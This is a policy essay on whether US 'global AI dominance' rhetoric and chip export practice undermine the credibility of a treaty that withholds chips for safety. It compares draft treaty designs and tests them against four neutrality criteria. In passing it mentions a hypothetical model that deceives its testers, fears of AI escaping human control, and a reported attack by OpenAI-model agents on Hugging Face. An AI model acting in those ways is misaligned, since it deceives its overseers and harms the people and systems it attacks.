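# US "AI dominance" rhetoric and the credibility of a neutral AI treaty

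## How an AI treaty could be enforced by withholding chips

An AI treaty is a binding agreement between states that limits or supervises the development of the most capable AI systems. No such treaty exists, but since 2024 researchers have published several designs for one. They fear that systems far more capable than people could escape human control, help small groups make biological weapons, or upset the military balance between the great powers. A state that stays outside such a treaty could continue the work that members have given up. Under several of the designs, members would therefore deny outsiders and rule-breakers the advanced chips used to train and run the most capable models, along with the equipment to make them. Some designs would also deny them cloud access to these chips.

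The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, without any treaty. It also published an AI Action Plan in 2025 titled *Winning the Race*, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the Trump administration's announced aim of "global AI dominance". If Washington later wanted a safety treaty enforced by withholding chips, other states might not believe that a measure they had so far seen used for American advantage was now meant to protect everyone.

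### Why chips

To build a frontier model, a developer needs skilled staff, data, algorithms and computing power. Algorithms can be shared in a paper or an email, and nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) once a company has released them. Chips are easier to withhold because they have to be manufactured, shipped and installed.

The AI chip supply chain depends on a few companies. As of 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC of Taiwan holds around 90 percent of the market for fabricating their main processors. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms dominate the market for the specialized memory.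 *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) puts the combined contribution of the United States and its democratic allies at more than 90 percent of the supply chain's value. A handful of governments could therefore agree to withhold chips and enforce that decision, at least for a while.

The number of chips also matters, because a small cluster takes too long to train an advanced model. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that, on optimistic but realistic assumptions, that cluster would need two years to perform 10^24 operations. This is about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in mid-2025. A developer who wants to move faster therefore needs thousands of chips, which require a building and a great deal of electricity. Intelligence services can probably find data centres with as few as about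 10,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether a data centre with 1,000 could be found, and they expect real difficulty below 100. Chips also last only a few years, so a state without a supplier falls further behind each time its chips need replacing.

Another argument for withholding chips is timing. A rule about training applies to a developer who already has the computing power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that export controls are among the few tools that can stop a dangerous build-up before it happens, because they operate at the border.

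Chip controls have gaps, however. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three things that the current US controls depend on but cannot themselves provide: a check on what buyers do after the sale, detection of chips diverted through third countries, and a way to stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent power in the cloud or pooling weaker chips. China also has an emerging chip industry of its own. Better algorithms weaken the controls further. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a job that would take sixteen chips two years today would take them under three months if the developer started two years later. Their draft agreement therefore restricts some research as well as large training runs. Rendall and colleagues expect that, in the long run, better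 algorithms will probably make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware anyway.

Chip leaks make third countries' trust more valuable, because someone has to police re-exports. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reports that the US has already extended its chip restrictions to several such countries, mainly because it feared that chips sent there would end up serving Chinese entities.

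### Who would decide, and who would go without

The most detailed draft agreement, with fifteen articles, comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably cause human extinction. Each party would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and seek approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also move every cluster larger than sixteen H100 chips, or their equivalent, into declared facilities open to inspection.

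Article VI of the draft sets a presumption of approval for sales of AI chips between parties, and a presumption of denial for sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to states that have not joined. Article I justifies this restriction as being "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". Non-parties could still rent supervised chips inside member countries, though the authors mention ending that access too if necessary. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, sets policy by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body that coordinates inspections. Article XII backs the trade rules by permitting sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against a project aimed at superintelligence, whether or not the state responsible has joined. The authors concede that the political will for all this does not yet exist.

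O'Keefe's Chips for Peace is a proposal for how the United States could use its lead in AI. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI (especially with poorer members) and together keep non-members from developing or acquiring high-risk systems. Their tools would include export controls on chips and perhaps on cloud computing and model weights. An intergovernmental body would issue standards, which each member would write into its own law. A member that failed to comply would risk being expelled and so losing access to frontier hardware and software. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core because they control the supply chain. O'Keefe leaves open whether a non-democracy could join, but warns that a successful Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the scheme unless China were a member.

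*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Parties would export large quantities of top chips only to states that comply with the safeguards of a new International Artificial Intelligence Agency. The paper treats the US export controls of October 2022 as the beginnings of such a regime and describes their purpose as curbing misuse "especially by non-allied states".

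*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, not a forecast, describes decisive action by Washington and Beijing that delays superintelligence to 2040. According to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox, the deal begins with those two governments and later includes every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain. Each government regulates its own companies, without a global regulator, and all of them can verify what the others are doing. According to the summary, this is feasible because about 99 percent of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that states can declare.

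Proposals also differ on who would grant export licences. One option in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) has members share a list of controlled destinations, so that an exporter in effect needs a licence from an international authority. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* leaves licensing to national export control agencies, which would consider the chip, buyer, declared use and quantity. With today's supply chain, the second arrangement would often leave the decision to the same American officials who refuse export licences now.

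### A trade ban that few called containment

The most favorable precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Article 4 required parties to stop importing those chemicals from states outside the treaty and, later, to stop exporting to them. The ban depended on whether a state had joined the treaty, not on its alliances. The United States, a leading producer, had to cut its own output. Non-parties could keep trading if a meeting of the parties found that they were complying with the limits. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, the promise of a fund to help pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. But the comparison makes withholding chips look more promising than it is. Industry found substitutes for the chemicals fairly quickly, and no government expected control of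 refrigerants to settle the balance of power, as some may expect of AI.

### Four tests of neutrality

A refusal to sell chips can serve quite different ends. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, set out two futures that make the point. In one, states together build the means to halt dangerous AI development, with controls on chips as one lever. In the other, a US national project races ahead, tries to keep its lead over every other country and seeks unilateral control of AI worldwide. The second is a form of containment, which means holding back a rival's growth in power whatever the rival does. The first is collective safety enforcement: denial under agreed rules, applied to any state that breaks or stays outside them, for the protection of all. A buyer whose order Washington has just turned down cannot tell which of the two has happened to him. He has to look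 at the rule behind the refusal, and four things about it are open to checking:

1. The rule names conduct and not countries.
2. It binds the states that enforce it.
3. Someone other than the main beneficiary decides.
4. Denial ends when the target complies.

A rule that passes all four is credibly neutral, meaning that it favours no state by name or in effect and that outsiders can confirm this for themselves.

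The MIRI draft does best on the second test. American companies would face the same ceiling as companies elsewhere, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the US technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. The draft is only partly neutral on the first test. It singles out no targets, since any state that has not joined is a non-party, whether ally or rival, but it does name the two judges.

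Whether it passes the third test depends on which country is judging. The veto is valuable to Beijing because Washington could not tighten the rules alone. Brazil or Indonesia would see the two strongest AI powers judging violations. A challenge inspection needs the council's consensus, and under the general voting rule a finding of violation seems to need it too, so either power could apparently block a case against itself. The United States and China would still watch each other with their own intelligence services, but a state without satellites has no such fallback. Beijing's protection is also incomplete, because the veto does not cover the use of force. Under Article XII, any party may act first on credible evidence of a dangerous project, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

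The fourth test gives a mixed result. Joining restores access to chips, and protective action must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased. Yet a member in good standing could still fail to obtain chipmaking equipment, because every transfer requires the consent of the whole council, which would weigh the risk that the buyer might one day withdraw. A state that does withdraw must first hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues have a decent safety reason for this, since a country might join, build a chip factory and leave, and the factory would go on producing chips for years. But a government hoping to build its own industry would take such a clause as proof that the founders meant to keep theirs.

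O'Keefe's scheme does worse on the first test if only democracies may join, because it would then judge states by their form of government rather than their conduct. The essay likens the scheme's early form to COCOM, the Cold War committee through which Western states coordinated their embargo on the Communist bloc, and which was not seen as neutral. O'Keefe recognizes this danger and proposes procedures to restrain the "unilateral impulses" of the more powerful members. The Secure Chips Agreement looks the most neutral on paper, because it would judge states by their compliance with an international agency's safeguards, but it would inherit the reputation of the 2022 controls if it grew out of them.

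### The argument to test

Even a rule that passed all four tests on paper might fail to persuade if its sponsor had spent years using the same instrument for something else. That worry can be set out as an argument with five premises:

1. The United States has declared supremacy in AI to be its aim.
2. Its sales and denials of chips have served that aim.
3. States infer the purpose of a later measure from earlier words and conduct.
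4. China and neutral states, meaning those aligned with neither Washington nor Beijing on AI, do draw that inference about the United States.
5. No available act would reverse the inference in time.

Therefore other states would not believe a later safety justification for chip denial.

A government that doubted a treaty's stated purpose might still sign because it needed chips, and Scher and colleagues describe the right to own chips as an incentive to join. Belief in that purpose matters more for cooperation that access to chips cannot secure, such as a third country's diligence in catching smugglers or China's willingness to put its own chip factories under supervision.

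Premise 1 is the easiest to document. Evidence of a gap between slogan and policy would count against it, such as official texts that use "dominance" to mean a large share of world sales, or in which the US government accepts limits on its own developers. A formal withdrawal of the aim would also count against it.

Premise 2 fails if American decisions about chips have followed some other purpose. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls and has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that it has not consistently behaved like a country in a race. This is less damaging to the premise than it looks, because a government may sell chips for money or to keep customers dependent, and neither motive has much to do with safety. Better evidence against the premise would be the US refusing chips to an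 ally because of unsafe conduct, or selling them to a rival that had met a safety condition.

The third premise is a claim about how governments reason, so history can test it. A counterexample would be a rival that accepted an arms agreement from a state openly seeking supremacy because of inspection alone. A government can promise neutrality without giving anything up, whether or not it is sincere. The same may be true of boasts about dominance, which may be aimed at voters. A foreign government that discounts the promises for this reason should also discount the boasts, and must then judge the US almost entirely by its conduct.

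Evidence for or against premise 4 must come from Chinese and third-country sources. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Beijing would see a deal preserving a decisive American advantage as containment by technical means. This is a commentator's plausible prediction, not direct evidence of Beijing's view. Official Chinese statements accepting limits on chips for safety's sake would count against the premise, as would statements from neutral governments attributing export refusals to smuggling rather than American ambition. If Beijing had read every American control as containment before any president spoke of dominance, the premise could still hold, but the rhetoric would explain very little.

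Premise 5 is the boldest, because a single feasible act would refute it. The act would have to be a signal that a state with hostile aims would lose too much by imitating. The MIRI draft contains candidates, such as giving Chinese inspectors in American facilities the power to withhold approval for a training run. Another is an American pause. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would then catch up in around six months.

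Friedman's main objection bears on premise 5. He argues that the AI 2040 plan would appeal to China because it offers access to algorithms and time for Chinese firms to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. If he is right, acts that would convince rivals exist but are politically out of reach, which is enough for the premise. The words "in time" add another constraint, because Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the security features needed for reliable remote monitoring of chips were two to five years of development away. On-site inspections need no new hardware, though, so a government determined to convince its rivals could begin with those.

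## Dominance as a declared aim of US policy

American officials have given several reasons for wanting to lead the world in AI, some of which should worry other governments more than others. One is safety. If a country's developers are a year ahead and find that a new model deceives its testers, they can pause for six months to fix it and still be first. Another is military security, since a government wants to keep its adversaries from acquiring weapons and intelligence tools that it cannot match. A government may also want permanent supremacy over every other country as an end in itself.

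US policy documents mix these aims, sometimes within one sentence. The aims differ in who the lead is over, how large it has to be, and what the government would trade it for. A lead sought for safety gives the leader time for precautions. The leader expects to use that time, and the lead is no longer needed once rivals are equally careful. A military lead has to hold only against adversaries, and officials can measure it against a particular threat. Supremacy requires a lead over allies too, and there is no point at which that lead is large enough.

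Hardly any government would admit to seeking dominance for its own sake, and the Trump administration does not quite do so. In Executive Order 14179 of January 23, 2025, Trump made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and gave human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security as the reasons. The order therefore presents dominance as a means. But foreign governments will want to know whether those reasons ever limit the pursuit of dominance, because if they don't, the policy will look much the same to outsiders as seeking dominance for its own sake.

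### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) in July 2025. Its introduction is signed by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, secretary of state and acting national security adviser. They call the plan a "roadmap to victory" in the AI race. The recommendations, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces in full, are more varied than that phrase suggests. The table sorts the main passages by the aim each fits best.

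| Passage in the plan | What the White House wants | Closest aim |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's opening quotation | "Unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" | Supremacy |
| Introduction, on the race | The largest AI ecosystem, and with it the power to set world standards | Supremacy |
| Pillar I, on the armed forces | AI that preserves "global military preeminence" | Military security |
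| Pillar I, on interpretability | Research into why models behave as they do | Safety, largely for military use |
| Pillar III, on exports | American hardware, models and standards in use around the world | Supremacy, as market share |
| Pillar III, on chip controls | No advanced chips for adversaries | Military security and supremacy |
| Pillar III, on testing models | Early warning of cyber and weapons risks | Safety and military security |
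| Pillar III, on biosecurity | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA, at home and then abroad | Safety |

Some of these assignments are debatable. The opening quotation could be assigned to the military aim, since Trump calls dominance "a national security imperative". But he wants it to be unquestioned and unchallenged, and a country can be secure without dominance of that kind. He also refers to "global competitors", which on its face includes France as well as China.

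Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio compare the AI contest to the space race. The comparison is odd, because the race to the moon had a finish line and the winner could not stop others from going later. In AI, they expect the winner to set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits, so winning means keeping the lead indefinitely. They write that "the United States and its allies" must win, so allies would share in the victory, though not necessarily the leadership.

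They measure the lead by the size of an "AI ecosystem", roughly the whole industry from chips to applications. The plan does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches people at all intellectual work. This leaves more room for a treaty than the slogans suggest. The treaty designs would cap the most capable systems, and a country could accept such a cap while its companies kept selling most of the world's chips and AI services.

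The export passages partly fit this milder reading. The White House wants full-stack export packages, which bundle chips, models, software and applications for foreign buyers. Companies routinely seek a large market share, and no safety treaty would have to take it from them. But the White House also intends these sales to align buyers with the United States. It wants to turn the present lead into "an enduring global alliance", offers the technology to countries "willing to join", and warns that these countries would turn to America's rivals if America failed to supply them.

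The passage on chip controls bears most directly on a treaty, because in it the White House explains why it denies chips to adversaries. It argues that computing power brings economic strength and new military capabilities, so denying it to adversaries is "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". It does not mention the danger that AI might pose to everyone. Officials are to explore location checks on advanced chips to make sure that none are in "countries of concern", whatever the chips are used for. A safety treaty would need similar checks to keep track of chips. If they are first used to police controls on China, Beijing will find it harder to accept them later as neutral.

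The White House also proposes using secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule against allies that sell what the United States refuses to sell. The rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

The plan also addresses the risks of AI. The White House concedes that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood", and it calls for research into interpretability and control, partly because the armed forces cannot rely on systems whose behaviour they cannot predict. It wants the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test how much frontier models could help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It argues that because America leads, the risks in its models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. This is a safety argument for a lead, because the leader sees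 the risks first. But the plan goes no further than research and testing. Developers take part as partners, and the White House does not explain what would happen to a model that failed.

The White House goes further on biosecurity. It would require institutions that receive federal research money to use suppliers of synthetic DNA that screen both orders and customers, and it would enforce this rule rather than rely on promises. It would then work with allies and partners to spread the practice. The rule covers specific conduct, binds Americans first and protects anyone whom an engineered pathogen might reach. The administration can evidently write the kind of measure that a neutral treaty needs, but it did not write one for AI developers, who must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" according to the first pillar. None of the recommended actions would have the United States slow down,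 or accept a limit on condition that a rival accepts it too.

In the White House's press release for the plan, *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable". This is a stock phrase, but it could be awkward for the government if it might later want to negotiate. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025), an article in the national security publication Lawfare, concluded that the administration regards AI dominance as the foundation of national security. If that is right, the military aim has merged with the aim of supremacy, and officials may no longer distinguish between having enough AI capability and having the most.

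### What officials told foreign audiences

The plan uses the word "dominance" six times, not counting the name of an energy council, but never in its pillar on diplomacy. Officials have also used softer words than "dominance" in their main speeches abroad, which were otherwise blunt.

Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* quotes him as saying that the United States is the leader in AI and that the administration "plans to keep it that way". He added that the country has every component of the technology, including advanced chip design. He also accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it for military intelligence and propaganda, as The American Bazaar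 reported, and promised to protect American AI and chips from theft.

Vance acknowledged that not all safety concerns would disappear, and he offered American partnership to everyone present. But he refused to sign the summit's final statement (Deseret News, 2025, citing Reuters), while China signed it.

Kratsios addressed the UN Security Council on September 24, 2025, directly after China's executive vice foreign minister had backed a central role for the UN. In his most quoted sentence, as worded in Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, he rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". According to the machine-made transcript in United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Kratsios thanked Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who had just told the council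 that humanity might lose control of AI, then listed "so-called existential risk" among the "ideological fixations" that he said endanger progress. He also said the United States wanted its AI to be the global gold standard and would help allies and trade partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" with American technology.

Kratsios did not mention dominance or a race in his remarks to the UN. Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praises him for saying there that the United States would lead the world in AI "in perpetuity", but this is the commentator's interpretation, not something Kratsios said. Foreign diplomats could draw the same conclusion from public documents. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* points out that Trump's July 2025 executive order on AI exports gives continued American technological dominance as its objective.

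Kratsios repeated the message at a summit in New Delhi on February 20, 2026. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, noting that the administration had said this many times, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily as *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

These speeches rule out some treaties more clearly than others. At the UN, Kratsios objected to control by international bodies and praised the "prudence and cooperation of statesmen" and the sovereignty of nations. That objection rules out the Secure Chips Agreement, which would create a new international agency, but it might not rule out the deal in *AI 2040*, under which each government regulates its own companies and checks on the others. In New Delhi he left out the reference to international bodies, and the shorter sentence, taken literally, excludes nearly any treaty. Axios (2025) had already concluded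 after the UN meeting that the United States might stay outside any global agreement on AI disasters.

None of this proves that the United States wants supremacy, since a government may reject global rules because it distrusts bureaucracies or wants to protect its sovereignty. But a safety regime has to bind the states that enforce it, and the United States has told three international gatherings in a row that it does not intend to be bound.

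### What is new since Biden

Biden administration officials called for a lead without a limit before Trump did. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told a technology conference that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. He said this was no longer enough for the most basic ones, such as advanced logic and memory chips, where "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." Three weeks later the Commerce Department issued the first controls on AI chips. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said there was no way the United States would let China catch up.

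Sullivan is as open-ended as Trump about how much of an advantage the US needs. A Chinese official comparing their statements could reasonably question whether anything but the wording had changed.

The scope of the aim did widen under Trump, who seeks global dominance in all of AI. Sullivan was speaking of particular technologies, and in April 2023 he described the controls as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning tight restrictions on a few items. He denied that they amounted to a technology blockade. Beijing did not accept this, and its UN representative was still complaining about the "small yard" in 2025. But Biden's officials at least claimed a limit, which outsiders could compare with the list of controlled goods.

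Biden's government also took steps that fit a safety aim. In 2023 it joined China and more than two dozen other countries in the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable models might do catastrophic harm. It held talks with China on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. These steps were modest, and the reporting rule did not prevent anyone from training a model. But an official who defended chip controls as a safety measure could have cited the rule as a light burden that Washington had also put on its own companies.

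Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and the White House lists the order among the previous administration's "dangerous actions" in the Action Plan. The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026) notes that he issued a fuller order only in June 2026, more than 16 months later. Losing the counterweights in Biden's order probably matters more to other governments than the change in wording from "lead" to "dominance".

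### The call for an AI Manhattan Project

Foreign commentators who argue that Washington is racing for superintelligence often cite a recommendation from the last weeks of Biden's term. On November 19, 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its annual report to Congress. Its first recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability".

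The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people across all cognitive domains and would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". It proposed that Congress give the executive branch multiyear contracting authority and the money to pay leading AI, cloud and data centre companies to do the work. It also proposed that the secretary of defense give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority the Pentagon can attach to an order.

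Congress created the commission in 2000 to study the security implications of economic relations with China. Congressional leaders of both parties choose its twelve members. It holds hearings and gives advice, but it cannot legislate, fund programmes or direct agencies. Its recommendation is therefore not US policy, though a foreign reader could easily mistake it for that.

The commission's case depended on China's aims. There is plenty of public evidence of Chinese ambition in AI generally, including a 2017 plan to lead the world in the field by 2030 and the army's interest in AI for warfare, but much less evidence of a state programme to reach AGI first. Within days of the report's publication, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the commission had not shown that such a programme existed, and that its proposal could start the race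 it assumed was already under way.

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir, defended the proposal in an interview with Reuters. He said that China was "racing towards AGI" and that countries that were first to exploit rapid technological change had often shifted the balance of power. The first claim had some support, since the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek had openly made AGI his goal, but even in China a company's ambition is not the same as a state programme. The second claim implies that a country should want to be first whatever its rivals intend, which comes close to seeking supremacy for its own sake. Trump later made Helberg an under secretary of state with responsibility for economic affairs.

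Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who themselves wanted to restrict chips, made the best-known objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that a Manhattan Project for AI assumes that rivals would accept a lasting imbalance of power, or the risk of a catastrophe, rather than act to prevent it. In their view, rivals would learn of the project because satellites can see the enormous data centres it would need and foreign services could recruit from its many employees. Rivals would then sabotage it, first with cyberattacks and perhaps later with missiles. They expect the threat of sabotage to deter any state from a bid for sole control, a situation they call mutual assured AI malfunction.

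I doubt that sabotage would work so reliably, particularly against a project spread over many sites, but the objection's point about motives does not depend on that. Hendrycks and his co-authors want chip controls mainly to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and rogue states. If a government using such controls announced a sprint for AGI, that purpose would be much harder to believe.

Congress did not establish such a programme in the year after the recommendation, but the executive branch adopted the Manhattan Project comparison. In April 2025, while offering federal land for data centres, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the global race for AI dominance "the next Manhattan project". On November 24, 2025, Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which he described as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order's opening lines describe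 America as being in a race for "global technology dominance" in AI.

The order's contents are much more modest. It directs the Energy Department to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers to federal scientific data, train models on that data and apply them to problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. It sets no AGI target, and carrying it out depends on money that Congress has not yet appropriated. The commission's November 2025 report proposed a different national goal, American leadership in quantum computing by 2030.

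So the recommendation is weak evidence for premise 1. It shows that a bipartisan body close to Congress was willing to ask for a race to AGI, but the administration liked the label and later attached it to a science programme. A foreign intelligence service would notice the difference between the race and the programme, though a foreign parliament or newspaper might not. Governments that depend on parliaments and newspapers would have to answer to them for any treaty they signed with Washington.

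### Guardrails and second place

By September 2026, some AI developers were asking for more oversight. On September 12, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development. The essay followed several hacks by AI agents, including a July attack by OpenAI models on the AI company Hugging Face. On September 14, Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (The Korea Times, *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI*, 2026). He alleged a conspiracy against AI and data centres that he said pleased only China. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, counted this as his third rejection of calls for AI safety regulation in three days.

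Trump stated the aim most plainly in the same posts. According to an extract from the Axios report beneath a forum post by Corky (2026), *Trump Says He Is the Only Guardrail Needed for AI*, he called the fear of AI "taking over the World" a hoax and wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He also said the United States was leading "China, and all others" and would continue to do so. If the aim were purely military, the United States would not need to lead all others.

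Vance was wary for a different reason. He found it strange that so many frontier companies were "begging the government to regulate them", and suspected "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*. The magazine took him to mean that large firms might secure rules that favoured them over their competitors. He had made a similar point in Paris, where he said that heavy regulation would unfairly benefit incumbents. The suspicion is reasonable, and other states would have the same one about an American offer to police the world's chips for safety's sake, because in both cases the party that is ahead is proposing rules that might hold the others back.

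Trump sounded more flexible in November. CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) dates his interview with Ross Douthat to November 8, five days after the Republicans lost the House and the Senate. According to the second-hand account in Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026), he said he did not mind guardrails on AI safety but did not want "to put us in a deep second position". He said China was a year behind, and that if the United States did not have super intelligence (SI), his administration's term for advanced AI, "China's going to have it". Freedom Bunker also attributes to Trump the line that racing China "makes it worth the risk", though the next question suggests that Douthat had offered this as a summary. Trump himself said the risk is "not nearly as real" as others claim.

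Trump's remark about guardrails is the best evidence against premise 1 in anything he said that autumn. Someone who fears second place, unlike someone who wants supremacy for its own sake, might accept guardrails if his rival accepted them too, and a treaty exists to make that exchange possible. Trump came close to naming this condition when he complained that "China has no guardrails". The complaint is inaccurate, since China has required security assessments of many public AI services since 2023, although those rules deal more with content than with loss of control. In principle, inspectors could verify whether China has guardrails. Trump's government had also agreed in September to open a dialogue with Beijing on super intelligence.

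There are reasons not to rely on this too heavily. Trump named no guardrail that he would accept. If China really is a year behind, the United States already has the extra time that a lead is supposed to provide for safety, but he did not offer to use any of it. The control he did describe was personal. He told Douthat that the Justice Department had warned the head of a big AI company to "get ready to go to jail", and that the man then changed his ways. In September he had similarly claimed credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He may have restrained both, but other governments cannot verify what happens in a telephone call, and restraint that depends on one man ends when he leaves office or changes his mind.

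### How far the premise holds

Premise 1 holds for the executive branch since January 2025 if it is read as a claim about what the United States has declared. Trump put global AI dominance into an executive order, his senior advisers built a national plan around it, and he was still promising a lead over all others in September 2026. The administration has not formally withdrawn the aim. Officials nearly always give a reason for it, and in the passages on biosecurity and on testing models the reason is partly safety, so it would be an overstatement to say that the United States wants supremacy purely for its own sake. More accurately, the United States has declared that it aims for a lasting lead over every other country, and it has never stated how large a lead would be enough or what it would accept in exchange.

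For chips, that version also fits Sullivan's 2022 speech. A future president could therefore drop the word "dominance" without removing the problem.

What the US wants to lead in has also changed. In 2025 the White House wanted the largest AI industry, which was compatible with a cap on the most dangerous systems. By November 2026 Trump was speaking of super intelligence as something that either America or China would have. A treaty would have to limit super intelligence, so the declared aim now conflicts with it more directly than when the Action Plan appeared.

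A new president can quickly reverse most of these declarations. Trump cancelled Biden's order within a day of taking office, and a successor could do the same to Trump's. Rivals may find this somewhat reassuring, but a new president could just as easily reverse a promise of neutrality backed only by a predecessor's signature.

A state can seek supremacy and still sincerely fear a danger that threatens everyone. But premise 1 leaves out that US officials have called this danger a hoax and an ideological fixation, which may be harder to reconcile with such a fear. They would have to explain what changed their minds before they could ask other countries to go without chips because of it. A serious accident might explain the change, as might a new administration that never shared their view.

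## Who is sold American AI chips and who is refused them

A foreign government can judge what Washington wants by who gets American AI chips, as well as by speeches. According to Premise 2, American sales and refusals have served the aim of dominance. If so, they should depend more on a buyer's nationality and value to American industry than on how the buyer uses the chips.

### A programme to sell the whole stack

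On July 23, 2025, the day the White House published the Action Plan, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which created the American AI Exports Program. The order calls for the worldwide adoption of American AI technologies, standards and "governance models". Its stated purpose is "to strengthen relationships with our allies and secure our continued technological dominance". Trump's January 2025 order treated dominance as a means to prosperity and security, while this one treats it as an end that exports serve. The mention of governance models is awkward for Kratsios, who tells foreign audiences that his government rejects global governance of AI.

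A sale under the Program starts with a group of companies. They form a consortium and assemble a full-stack export package, which has five layers:

1. Chips, servers, storage, cloud services and networking
2. Systems for preparing and labelling data
3. AI models
4. Security for those models
5. Applications for fields such as education, health care and farming

The consortium then sends the Department of Commerce a proposal listing the target countries, the federal help it wants, and who would build, own and run the data centres. The Department of Commerce (2026) invited proposals for 90 days from April 1, 2026. Some consortia offer all five layers on a standing basis, while others form for a single deal and supply only the layers required.

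Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026) reports that an American company with no foreign parent must lead any standing consortium. Foreign companies may join unless they are Chinese-controlled, and the consortium's export package must exclude Chinese technology from all its key layers. Commerce presumes that a package is American enough if at least 51 percent of the hardware's value comes from US manufacturing. Americans must also own and control at least 51 percent of the company that supplies the model.

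The commerce secretary chooses the winning proposals based on the US national interest, after consulting the secretaries of state, war and energy and the president's science office. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* explains that a proposal generally has a stronger case if American involvement could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology. A government that is wavering is therefore a more attractive customer than one that has never considered a Chinese supplier.

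Winning consortia get priority for export licences, introductions to foreign officials and better access to public finance. The order lists direct loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance and feasibility studies, and a group under the secretary of state coordinates them. The order commits no particular sum, and all of this support depends on money from Congress.

In practice, a buyer accepts a system with almost no Chinese technology in it, an American-controlled model, and chips that remain under US export law after delivery, though the order does not list buyers' duties separately. The State Department is also supposed to help partner countries create "pro-innovation" rules that suit American AI systems. The order contains no provision for buyers to limit what they train or to report dangerous results.

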